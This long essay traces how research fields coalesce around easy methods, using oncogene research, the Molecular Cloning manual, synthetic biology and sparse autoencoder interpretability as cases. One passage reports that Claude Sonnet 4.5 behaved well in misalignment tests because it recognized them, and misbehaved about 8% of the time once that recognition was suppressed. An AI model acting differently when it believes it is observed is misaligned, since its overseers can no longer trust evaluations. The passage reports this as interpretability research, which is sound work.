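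ARENA also asked participants whether their career goals had changed during the course, which is closer to asking whether it influenced their research topics. In summer, 18 of the 26 participants said their goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. That many shifts in five weeks make an influence on topics more likely. But ARENA does not report what the goals were before or after. Some participants may have moved toward interpretability and others away from it, and some may only have become more confident that they wanted to work in AI safety.

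Participants also estimated how long they would have taken to learn the interpretability material alone. The average was 3.5 weeks in the course before January's, 3.2 weeks in January and 2.4 weeks in summer. The drop could reflect better AI tutors and coding agents, or a more academic group of participants. One participant said the main benefit of attending was the structure and motivation to work through the material. If participants could have learned it without the course, any influence ARENA has on the field's questions may come mainly through its free exercises, which reach people the surveys do not cover.

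The topics of final projects would be much better evidence, but ARENA's reports on its two 2026 courses do not list them. ARENA could compare the projects from before and after it expanded its curriculum. The two courses were only four months apart and had much the same staff, schedule and venue. If projects on activation oracles or attribution graphs became common only in summer, after ARENA had started teaching those topics, the new material would be a likely cause.

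The two courses had 29 and 26 participants, most of whom probably worked in pairs or small groups, so only a large change would stand out. The summer participants were also more academic, and interest in the new methods may have been growing everywhere. ARENA could partly allow for these factors by asking all applicants about their preferred topics before making admissions decisions and again a year later. First papers would be a better measure than final projects, because a project done in the last week of a course will naturally use what the course has just taught.

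## Tools: how an easy method attracts a field

A newcomer with a few weeks for a first project will usually choose a method that gives results quickly. If a method comes with free code, ready-made materials and a score to improve, people may adopt it regardless of what their mentors or courses recommend. Cancer researchers seem to have done this around 1980, when laboratories from many specialties began studying cancer genes. Interpretability researchers similarly rushed to sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024, and one of the leading teams later suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

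### How cancer became a genetic problem

Until the mid-1970s, most researchers studied cancer as a disease of the cell, the immune system, hormones or the whole body. Molecular biologists did little of this work because their methods suited bacteria and viruses better than animals. That changed with *recombinant DNA*, a set of techniques for cutting a gene out of one organism and putting it into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies. By 1977, biologists could also read a gene's sequence fairly quickly.

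A few researchers used these techniques to look for genes that cause cancer. Some were tumor virologists, who had found that normal cells contain genes related to the ones that let certain viruses cause tumors. Others, including the molecular biologist Robert Weinberg, transferred DNA from tumors into other cells to see which genes made them cancerous. By 1983, Weinberg and his colleagues thought that both groups had found the same class of genes. According to their theory, certain normal genes can turn into *oncogenes*, which make a cell multiply out of control.

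In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura explains why so many others joined them. She interviewed scientists, students and administrators and observed laboratories at work. She argues that the theory and the techniques formed a package. The techniques let a laboratory manipulate genes, and the theory gave it a reason to choose particular genes and a way to interpret the results.

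The package supplied plenty of what Fujimura calls *doable problems*. A problem is doable when scientists have the techniques to investigate it, their laboratory has or can easily get the staff, equipment and money, and the results will satisfy an audience such as a journal or a funder. In late 1983, one researcher described his work to her as a series of obvious steps: identifying a protein that helps make cells cancerous, cloning its gene, then sequencing it. He said money for sequencing was always available, though the work might not solve the cancer problem.

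The steps had also become easy to learn. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method of sequencing DNA, tested it with a student who had never sequenced anything. The student worked out about 1,000 letters of genetic code in seven months, and finished the rest of a small ring of bacterial DNA in the next six. By 1986, machines did much of this work. Laboratories that had isolated an oncogene also sent out samples of matching DNA, which others could use to find the gene in their own cells. One laboratory got so many requests that a technician handled them full-time, until the laboratory passed the job to a nonprofit supplier.

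Different groups joined oncogene research for different reasons. Tumor virologists were losing support because their viruses had explained so little human cancer, and in 1980 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) decided to break up its virus program. Studying genes in normal human cells gave them a problem closer to the disease. For molecular biologists, oncogenes were a way into a well-funded field. Students could get short projects and learn skills that employers wanted. One graduate student in immunology switched to an oncogene on a professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it." In Fujimura's view, by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

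The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that includes the NCI, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The real growth was probably smaller, because the NIH created the category only in 1983, and scientists after that had good reason to describe existing work as oncogene research. But NIH support for all genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987, from $16.3 million to $194.4 million.

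Fujimura's interviews are good evidence about what attracted people, but weaker evidence that ease mattered more than the promise of the theory, since the easy technique and the theory became available at about the same time. An equally easy technique with no exciting theory attached would have been a useful comparison.

### *Molecular Cloning*

Much of the practical knowledge spread through a single book. In *Recipes for recombining DNA* (2020), Creager traces the book to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory that had hosted the phage course. Nancy Hopkins taught a tumor virus course there in 1979, but enrollment was low, partly because most universities could already teach the subject. She argued that people needed a course on cloning genes from animals and other higher organisms, taught by Tom Maniatis, whose group was leading development of the methods. When the laboratory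 advertised this course for 1980, 172 people applied for 16 places.

Participants spent three weeks at the bench, with lectures in the mornings and evenings. One assistant recalled that the experiments were hard to get working, even with experts in the room. A Dutch participant in the 1981 course wrote up all the techniques and tricks and sent his report around laboratories in the Netherlands, where people were delighted with it. James Watson, who directed Cold Spring Harbor, saw that a published version could reach many more people. Maniatis, Ed Fritsch and Joe Sambrook expanded the course material into *Molecular Cloning*, a 545-page manual that came out in 1982.

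The manual assumed little experience. Its drawings showed readers where to put their hands when pouring a gel. Its tables helped them choose between methods, and it explained enough biology for them to work out what had gone wrong. Its plastic binding let it lie flat on a bench. One reviewer reported that the procedures "nearly always work". The press sold 5,113 copies in the first month and 37,337 in 1983, more than all its other titles combined. A Russian translation followed in 1984 and a Chinese one in 1987. Throughout the 1990s, scientific papers cited the manual more than 10,000 times a year.

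Before anyone began writing the book, 172 people had applied to learn cloning, so the book did not create the demand. Two other changes also helped cloning spread. Until 1978, the NIH required most work on the DNA of higher organisms to take place in special containment facilities, which few universities had. It then began to relax the rules, just as investors were putting large sums into biotechnology. Creager accepts that both changes mattered but argues that they cannot explain how so many people who had finished their formal education learned the techniques so fast. The sales figures support this argument. The course could train 16 people a year, while the book reached more than 300 times as many buyers in a month. The book therefore probably influenced how fast and how far cloning spread more than it influenced how many biologists wanted to do it.

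### What cancer research lost and gained

The NCI's budget was barely growing, so money for oncogenes had to come from other research. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, told *Nature* in 1983 that it had cut spending on chemotherapy by about 30% over the previous six years because some of the work was no longer needed. Fujimura presents this cut as a result of the new focus on oncogenes and other molecular research. But oncogenes alone cannot have been responsible for much of it, because most of the cut came before they were popular, and the NIH was spending only $5.5 million on them in 1983. The money could still have gone to molecular biology more generally.

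Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a large cancer center in New York, also shifted from immunology to molecular biology, and its new head replaced the old leaders with molecular biologists. One senior investigator complained to Fujimura that young scientists needed quick data for their grant applications, so they avoided difficult fundamental problems and instead added a little to a "well-plowed field".

The new work was nevertheless very productive. J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's main advocates, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for showing that the cancer genes of certain viruses came from normal cells. Bishop (2003), in *What Causes Cancer*, summarized the genetic understanding of the disease for general readers. The research also led to trastuzumab, approved in the United States in 1998, which treats some breast cancers by targeting a protein that an oncogene produces, and imatinib, approved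 in 2001, which blocks the faulty protein behind one type of leukemia.

But immunology also had a great deal left to offer, so the method's popularity was a poor guide to the value of what it displaced. In 2011, regulators approved the first of a new class of drugs that block the signals restraining the immune system, which have since become standard treatments for several cancers. Many people who joined the oncogene bandwagon for their careers still ended up working on a good problem, but some of the people and institutions that left immunology gave up another good problem to do so.

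The *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science*, which discusses her later book on the same research, objects that she left out patients and took no moral position on how cancer research sets its priorities. This criticism is fair, because Fujimura explains why scientists found the work convenient but not whether they could have helped more people by doing something else.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

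Features overlap in a language model, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, which makes units confusing to examine one at a time. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished model to try to recover the separate features.

The autoencoder takes a list of activations, *x*, from one place in the model and encodes it as a much longer list of features, *f*, in which most entries are zero. Feature *i* gets its value in the same way as an ordinary unit, from a list of factors *w*ᵢ and an added constant *b*ᵢ:

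*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

It then decodes *f* to get an approximation of *x*. Each feature has a direction *d*ᵢ, which is a list as long as *x*, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the features' values:

approximation of *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Most versions also add a constant list at this step. Training adjusts the factors, constants and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

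loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between *x* and its approximation. The other term penalizes the use of features, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using long directions and tiny feature values. Training requires no labeled data.

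Suppose the model's activations contain only two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with these settings:

| Feature | Factors *w* | Constant *b* | *w*·*x* + *b* | Value *f* | Direction *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only feature 3 is active. The approximation is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), so the reconstruction error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98 and the loss is 0.99.

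Features 1 and 2 could have rebuilt *x* perfectly with values of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Feature 3 could also have rebuilt *x* perfectly, with a value of 5 and a loss of 1.00, so training favors the single feature that matches the whole pattern. The slightly worse approximation has an even lower loss because its smaller value reduces the penalty. Later designs were meant to fix this side effect, among other problems.

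Real autoencoders are far larger. Google DeepMind has trained some with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, a public model whose activations at each layer form a list of 3,584 numbers. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and guess what the feature represents. They can automate this by having a language model write an explanation from some examples and use that explanation to predict how active the feature will be on others. The better the predictions match the real values, the more interpretable the feature.

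### The rush of 2023 and 2024

Two papers made the method popular in the autumn of 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published theirs in September, and a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken followed in October with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both groups worked with small language models and found features that were much easier to interpret than individual units.

On the earlier paper, Cunningham listed the MATS fellowship as one of his affiliations, and the senior author, Lee Sharkey, has long been a MATS mentor. A fellow therefore helped start this line of research rather than just joining it. But the idea also came from outside the fellowship. Sharkey and two colleagues at a start-up had reported early results in December 2022, and Anthropic was studying the same problem.

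The large laboratories quickly took up sparse autoencoders. In early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and studying its basic science. Joseph Bloom, then one of Nanda's fellows, released trained autoencoders for GPT-2 in February 2024, and that summer DeepMind released a large collection called Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features respond. These free tools let newcomers study features without training an autoencoder.

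Many researchers designed new versions and compared them by how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few features it used. These scores made progress easy to measure, but they could mislead. One popular design replaced the penalty above with a count of active features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind pointed out that this count controls only how often features are active on average. Suppose one autoencoder has two features that are each active on 10% of words, while another has one active on 19% and one active on 1%. The count is the same for both, an average of 0.2 active features per word. But features that are active very often tend to be hard to interpret.

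The DeepMind team fixed this by adding the squares of the frequencies to the penalty. The squares add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for the first autoencoder and 0.19² + 0.01² = 0.0362 for the second, so training now discourages the overactive feature. This largely removed such features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The change is a sound improvement to the method but does not show that the method is useful.

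Some researchers did put autoencoder features to use in 2024. They removed bias from a classifier, found undesirable features in a model that scores answers by human preference, and stopped a language model from writing a certain kind of search pattern. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues called these results promising but noted that each concerned a single example and that the comparisons with other methods varied in rigor. They were also surprised by how few negative results anyone had published.

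### Tests against simpler methods

Kantamneni and Engels led their study in Nanda's stream at MATS. They trained probes on autoencoder features and compared them with ordinary probes on the model's activations, across many datasets and under difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the other methods did not consistently improve the results.

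*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a recurring pattern in which an autoencoder looked promising until the researchers found a strong simple method to compare it with, and then its advantage disappeared. The researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more convincing. It also suggests how weak comparisons could have made earlier results look better than they were.

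Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests that used *jailbreaks*, wording meant to trick the model into complying. Some of their examples put harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting the words. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks. They expected a probe using only a few autoencoder features to do well on this test because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

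The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' approximations of the activations. These did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations for familiar examples, but about 0.04 to 0.05 worse for unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

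This test was hard to win because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. The autoencoders also helped the team clean the linear probe's training data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to realize that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which a linear probe might otherwise have learned. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found such flaws more simply, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

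It is also unclear what a good autoencoder should have achieved. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts and on the judgment of whoever labels the examples, in which case no small set of features would capture it. Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but not enough to change course. They were persuaded by the wider pattern of poor results, including other groups' attempts to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in autoencoders.

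### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests that researchers can run today and that track a more distant goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only if those fail.

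The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate of such behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers measured how the model's activations differed between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real conversation, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method required neither an autoencoder nor a detailed account of the model's circuits.

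In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says his team learned little from its work on autoencoders in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve the standard scores. The team learned much more once it asked what the method could do. Autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behavior, but they did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

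Some readers thought the new approach would cause its own problems. One commenter on the announcement argued that people who choose projects by expected impact within ten years will miss important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every project has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the surviving projects will be those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

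The pragmatic approach resembles the boom it replaced in some ways. Proxy tasks give quick, clear results, and Nanda's team tries to stop and check its exploratory projects after two weeks. Both suit a fellow who has three months. But a good proxy task measures something people want for its own sake, while few people outside the field care how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations.

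Anthropic changed direction later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) says that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey emphasizes the new need to monitor models' activations directly, as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and to explain recent incidents in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. Both of the laboratories that did most to popularize autoencoders have now moved away from the goal that first made autoencoders attractive.

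The method remains in use. ARENA was still teaching it in the summer of 2026, along with attribution graphs, which rely on a close relative of the autoencoder. Researchers are trying it on other kinds of networks. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied it to a network that had learned a simple task through rewards. Some of the features were interpretable, but many never became active.

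### Did ease of entry drive the boom?

The timing of the free tools counts against the simplest version of this claim. Training good autoencoders for a large model is expensive, and newcomers could avoid that cost only after others had given away finished ones. DeepMind released its collection in the summer of 2024, when the rush was already well under way. Like *Molecular Cloning*, the tools probably brought in people who already wanted to use the method. But autoencoders for very small models were cheap to train from the start, so cost may never have been much of an obstacle to a first project.

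Linear probes provide a comparison that Fujimura's case lacked. They are older and simpler than autoencoders and take less compute, yet they attracted no similar rush among newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, so ease alone was not enough. A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to look for, while an autoencoder seemed to offer a list of everything the model represents. The idea that models store many features in overlapping patterns also gave researchers a sense of what they might find and why it would matter, as oncogene theory did in Fujimura's case.

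DeepMind's work also suggests that autoencoders attracted researchers more because they were promising than because they were easy to use. Its team was well funded and experienced, so it did not need an easy or inexpensive method to get started, but it still spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. The team says it hoped they would provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems easier.

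Anthropic's example probably also mattered. Commenting on DeepMind's announcement, one longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, who coined the field's name and leads Anthropic's interpretability research. An old disagreement may have influenced the critic's view, and it is hard to separate admiration for Olah from reasonable excitement about his team's results. Still, many newcomers learned about the method from Anthropic's paper, and most of them could not have judged whether it would work.

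Part of the boom in autoencoder research came from the field's growth. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Almost any method fashionable during that period would have gained many users. Counting autoencoder papers would therefore help only if they were counted as a share of all interpretability research.

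The most useful years for counting newcomers' projects would be 2025 and 2026, when leading researchers had lost much of their enthusiasm for the method but the tools were as easy to use as ever. The method's share of those projects should have held up if newcomers had come mainly because it was easy, and fallen if they had been following the laboratories. Nanda's own fellows moved on to other topics, but that may be because they worked closely with him and he had changed his mind. MATS publishes a dated list of its fellows' papers, so one could compare Nanda's fellows with those in other streams and with people outside the program.

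Ease more plausibly explains what people did after they joined. Researchers could improve a reconstruction score in a few weeks and show progress, which is much harder with a question such as whether autoencoders reveal a model's real concepts. Nanda's account of early 2024 fits this explanation well. But comparing autoencoders with linear probes would also have been easy, and few people did it before 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that many criticisms of older probing methods also apply to autoencoders. The comparisons were probably missing more because people didn't expect them in a good paper than because researchers couldn't make them.

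Free tools later helped to correct the field's enthusiasm for autoencoders. Kantamneni and Engels tested the ones DeepMind had released and found that simpler methods usually did as well. They did not have to train their own autoencoders or work at a large company to do this.

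## Engineering habits: standard parts, reverse engineering and overlooked work

People who take the same courses and use the same tools still bring different habits from earlier training. An engineer studying a complicated system will probably look for separate parts, ask what each one does and try to describe the whole as a design. Around 2000, a few computer scientists and electrical engineers approached living cells this way and helped found *synthetic biology*. Interpretability researchers have approached neural networks in much the same way, often comparing them to computer programs that a patient reader could decode.

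### From computer chips to cells

Tom Knight designed chips in MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He told IEEE Pulse that by about 1990 he expected transistors to stop working at a scale of about ten nanometers, because manufacturers place atoms only approximately. Biochemistry, by contrast, puts every atom of a protein in a definite position. Knight also read a proposal to study mycoplasmas, bacteria with only 500 to 700 genes, and concluded that some cells were simple enough to understand part by part.

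According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewiring Cells* (2011), he then spent five years taking nearly every MIT course in molecular biology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a microbiology laboratory inside the computer science department. Randy Rettberg, who had worked in the computer industry for 30 years, joined him there and started with about $800 worth of textbooks.

Knight found that each experiment he wanted to do required another to build the DNA for it. Biologists had some 30 ways of joining pieces of DNA, and their choice could depend on which enzymes were in the freezer. He pointed out that electrical engineers have basically one way to solder a wire. In 2003 he proposed a standard format for pieces of DNA, called *BioBricks*, so that anyone could join any two by the same steps. iGEM's *Assembly standard 10/Credit* describes it as the most widely adopted standard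 of its kind.

A BioBrick has a useful DNA sequence, such as a gene, in the middle and fixed sequences at both ends. Enzymes cut the ends so that the tail of one part sticks to the head of the next. The join leaves a short scar that the same enzymes cannot cut. The joined pair keeps the original outer ends, so it can be used as a single part and joined to others in the same way to build longer designs.

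Knight and Rettberg collected the parts in a shared registry modeled on the *TTL Data Book*, a 1,000-page catalog of electronic components. *Engineering BioBrick vectors from BioBrick parts* defines a part as a natural sequence with a definable biological function, and a standard part as one refined to meet agreed technical standards. Designers would combine parts into devices and devices into systems. People working at one level would then need to know little about the levels below, as Chen, Galloway and Smolke explain in *Synthetic biology* (2012).

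In January 2003, Knight, Rettberg and two colleagues, Gerald Sussman and Drew Endy, taught a short MIT course in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. Making the DNA took so long that nobody finished building a design, but the course grew into the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM. It had five teams in 2004 and 130 in 2010, and *Meeting report* describes a recent round with 400 projects. Each team gets a kit of standard parts, plans in spring, works in the laboratory in summer and presents in autumn. By 2011 the parts registry had more than 7,000 entries, thousands of them from students. The founders chose to build the field starting with students, partly because they expected established scholars to be hard to attract.

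This approach put questions of design first. A molecular biologist might ask how a bacterium controls one of its genes, while a synthetic biologist would ask whether the same control sequence could switch on any gene. *The PLOS ONE Synthetic Biology Collection* notes that papers in the field often focused on how to build something that works and offered less basic biological insight, and that established journals did not know how to handle them.

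The MIT group and others created this agenda. In 2000, before the course or the registry, *Nature* published two artificial gene networks from other groups, a switch and an oscillator. iGEM therefore spread an existing interest in gene circuits, while the emphasis on standard parts came largely from Knight and his colleagues.

### Why working parts made unreliable circuits

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built an oscillator by giving *E. coli* three genes arranged in a ring, each making a protein that blocks the next gene. When the first protein is plentiful, the second becomes scarce, which lets the third build up and block the first, so the levels should keep rising and falling. They did, with a period of about 160 minutes, but only about 40% of the cells visibly oscillated, and their timing was irregular. This disappointing result led Elowitz to study how much gene activity varies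 by chance between identical cells. The National Academies' *IDR Team Summary 5* calls the method that came out of this problem highly influential.

Devices also had to match one another. Ron Weiss, one of Knight's students, built genetic inverters, in which a high input makes a protein that switches the output gene off. Electronic components in the TTL family all treat an input below 0.8 volts as 0 and one above 2 volts as 1, but proteins have no such convention. If one device makes 10 units of a protein when off and 100 when on, but the next switches only at 500, the second device never switches, although each works by itself. In 2002, Yohei Yokobayashi, Weiss and Frances Arnold took a circuit with mismatched parts, mutated its genes at random and selected the cells in which it worked. They soon had a working circuit without calculating the right values.

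Ginkgo Bioworks, a company Knight cofounded, acknowledges that his standard cannot join sections of a protein. The scar between two BioBricks is usually eight letters long. Cells read the code for a protein three letters at a time, so eight extra letters put everything after them out of step. Some groups shortened the scar to six letters, while others designed new standards that do not work with Knight's parts.

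The registry also lacked much of the information that an electronics catalog provides. For example, Katsnelson's *Standardize What?* reported that its information on how strongly a part expresses a gene was weak. Jason Kelly, who trained in Endy's laboratory, worked on this problem. In 2009 he and his colleagues showed that measurements of a *promoter*, the sequence that starts the reading of a gene, varied with the test conditions and the instrument. Expressing each promoter's strength as a multiple of a reference promoter's strength cut that variation by about half.

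In 2013, Sriram Kosuri, Daniel Goodman and colleagues ran a much larger test of how parts behave in new combinations. They measured 12,563 pairings of promoters with *ribosome binding sites*, which affect how much protein a cell makes from each copy of a gene's message. When they predicted each protein level from the average strengths of the two parts, 64% of the levels were within a factor of two of the prediction, but the worst 5% were off by a factor of 13 on average. If a circuit needs five such genes and their errors are independent, all five will be within a factor of two of their predictions only 0.64⁵ ≈ 11% of the time.

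That same year, Vivek Mutalik, Endy and colleagues published parts redesigned to shield the start of each gene from the sequences around it. Genes came within a factor of two of their targets about 93% of the time. At that rate, five genes would all do so about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). The comparison is rough because the two groups used different parts and targets, but the redesign evidently helped. In 2016, a group led by Christopher Voigt used software to turn logical specifications into DNA, with gates insulated from one another. Of the 60 circuits the group built exactly as the software designed them, 45 gave the right output in every state.

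Laboratories themselves caused some of the disagreement between measurements. In iGEM's 2014 and 2015 measurement studies, participants at 88 institutions measured the same three pieces of engineered DNA in *E. coli*. The choice of instrument affected the ratios between the three measurements, but the strain of bacteria did not.

### The biologists' objections

Weiss recalled that few biologists understood or cared about the work in the early days. They became more interested when he began programming mammalian cells, because they could see a medical use. Knight explained the gap between biologists and engineers with an old joke. When a system turns out to be twice as complicated as expected, a biologist is delighted to have a paper to write, while an engineer wonders how to get rid of the complication.

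Critics thought this attitude misjudged living things. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* points out that most natural sequences do not come in standard, reusable form. In *Nature*, Kwok (2010) set out five challenges for the field, including poorly defined parts and unpredictable circuits. Synthetic biologists conceded much of this. OpenWetWare's *Reviews:Synthetic biology* admits that they could not fully predict even simple devices in engineered cells, and that the devices change the cells that host them. *Real-World Synthetic Biology*, a 2019 critique, rejects the idea that the field should always aspire to work like engineering, but accepts standard parts in teaching, where they let inexperienced teams achieve a lot quickly.

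Knight replied that biologists study nature in its full complexity and may regard simplifying a system as cheating, whereas engineers want the system to do something useful and need not care what it originally looked like. Rettberg was more modest. When asked whether one can build living systems from interchangeable parts, he answered "you can, sometimes", and added that programmers also run into problems they did not anticipate. Another defense, from a later discussion among five synthetic biologists including Voigt and Weiss (2014), is that small artificial networks are a way to test ideas about natural ones.

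The measurements support Rettberg's version. Parts did combine predictably in a well-studied bacterium, but that took years of work on how neighboring sequences interfere, a detail the catalog was supposed to let designers ignore. The engineers could also change a system that did not suit them. Knight, for example, has been deleting genes from a simple bacterium and rewriting the rest so that he can understand it. Interpretability researchers have mostly tried to understand trained networks as they are.

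### A network as a compiled program

Programmers write source code with readable names, such as *total = price × quantity*. A compiler turns this into a binary, a long series of numbers that instructs a processor to fetch, multiply and store values. The names are lost, but a skilled person can still work out what the program does by tracing the numbers. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to do the same for transformers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute the comparison with compiled programs to Chris Olah and explain that a network's units correspond to the program's variables.

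The comparison to reverse engineering sets a demanding standard. A probe can show that a model has a piece of information, but a reverse engineer also has to explain how the model computes and uses it. This standard led researchers to trace circuits such as induction heads, and in small networks they sometimes recovered an entire algorithm.

The best example, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites among the mechanisms that researchers have decoded, is modular addition. This is addition as on a clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turns each number *a* into an angle *wa* and stores the cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers using the identity

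cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and picks the highest.

On an ordinary clock, *w* could be 30°. For 7 + 8, the correct answer 3 scores cos(30° × 12) = 1, while 4 scores cos(30° × 11) ≈ 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours and *w* = 360°/113, the neighboring answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. To separate them, the network adds up scores for several values of *w*, all multiples of 360°/113. With the fortieth multiple, for example, the same neighbor scores only −0.61. Only the correct answer scores 1 for every value of *w*, so it has the highest total.

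A programmer would be unlikely to choose to add this way, so the researchers could not have guessed the algorithm from the task. They also explained why the network memorized its training examples long before it could do new sums. The circuit for addition had been forming gradually while the test scores stayed poor.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition, or several at once. Decoding one network may therefore reveal little about another that gives the same answers.

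The picture also leads researchers to look for separable parts. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and when a researcher disables one component of a language model, others may compensate, so the damage does not measure what the component normally contributes. Synthetic biologists had the same difficulty with parts that behaved differently in new surroundings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that changing a model's answer by altering a component does not establish that the component has a meaningful role, and that most research covers only parts of the reverse-engineering task.

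Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter proposed definition, which counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it traces the whole causal path from input to output. Most of the field's early work would fail this test, including the explanation of induction heads, which does not show how a model recognizes a repeated pattern or turns the heads' output into a prediction.

At the other extreme, Nanda has lowered the goal. Wiblin, summarizing their 2025 interview, suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if researchers combine it with other safeguards.

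Comparing a neural network to a compiled program can also mislead, because a program, unlike a trained network, is written on purpose. Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who do not understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". On this view, researchers should study how a model develops during training as well as the result. But the comparison has not stopped researchers from studying training. The modular addition study followed its network through training, and Saphra herself, with Sarah Wiegreffe, lists training among the mechanistic community's characteristic interests.

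The picture also probably does not depend on recruiting programmers. Decoding the addition circuit took trigonometry, and interpretability mentors at MATS favored applicants who were good at mathematics. The picture probably spread because prominent researchers used it and got striking results.

### How two communities came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the field's split to a move from images to language. When Olah first wrote about mechanistic interpretability in 2020, machine learning research centered on images. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP. People usually interpreted image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that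 matter most to an answer. The circuits approach was original in computer vision, and Olah coined the new term to distinguish it from saliency maps, which faced growing skepticism.

Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. NLP researchers had run BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting these models, since 2018, and the main ACL conference had added an interpretability track in 2020. NLP researchers already studied individual units, the directions in which models represent information, and *attention*, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words. Mechanistic researchers continued this work, often without knowing it.

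Many newcomers to interpretability research came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. Transformer reports other reasons for not publishing that the AI researcher David Krueger heard from people in AI safety: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Many NLP researchers did not know that the new community existed. ACL's rules on preprints, since relaxed, also discouraged newcomers from submitting papers.

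Saphra and Wiegreffe's history shows how much the two literatures overlap.

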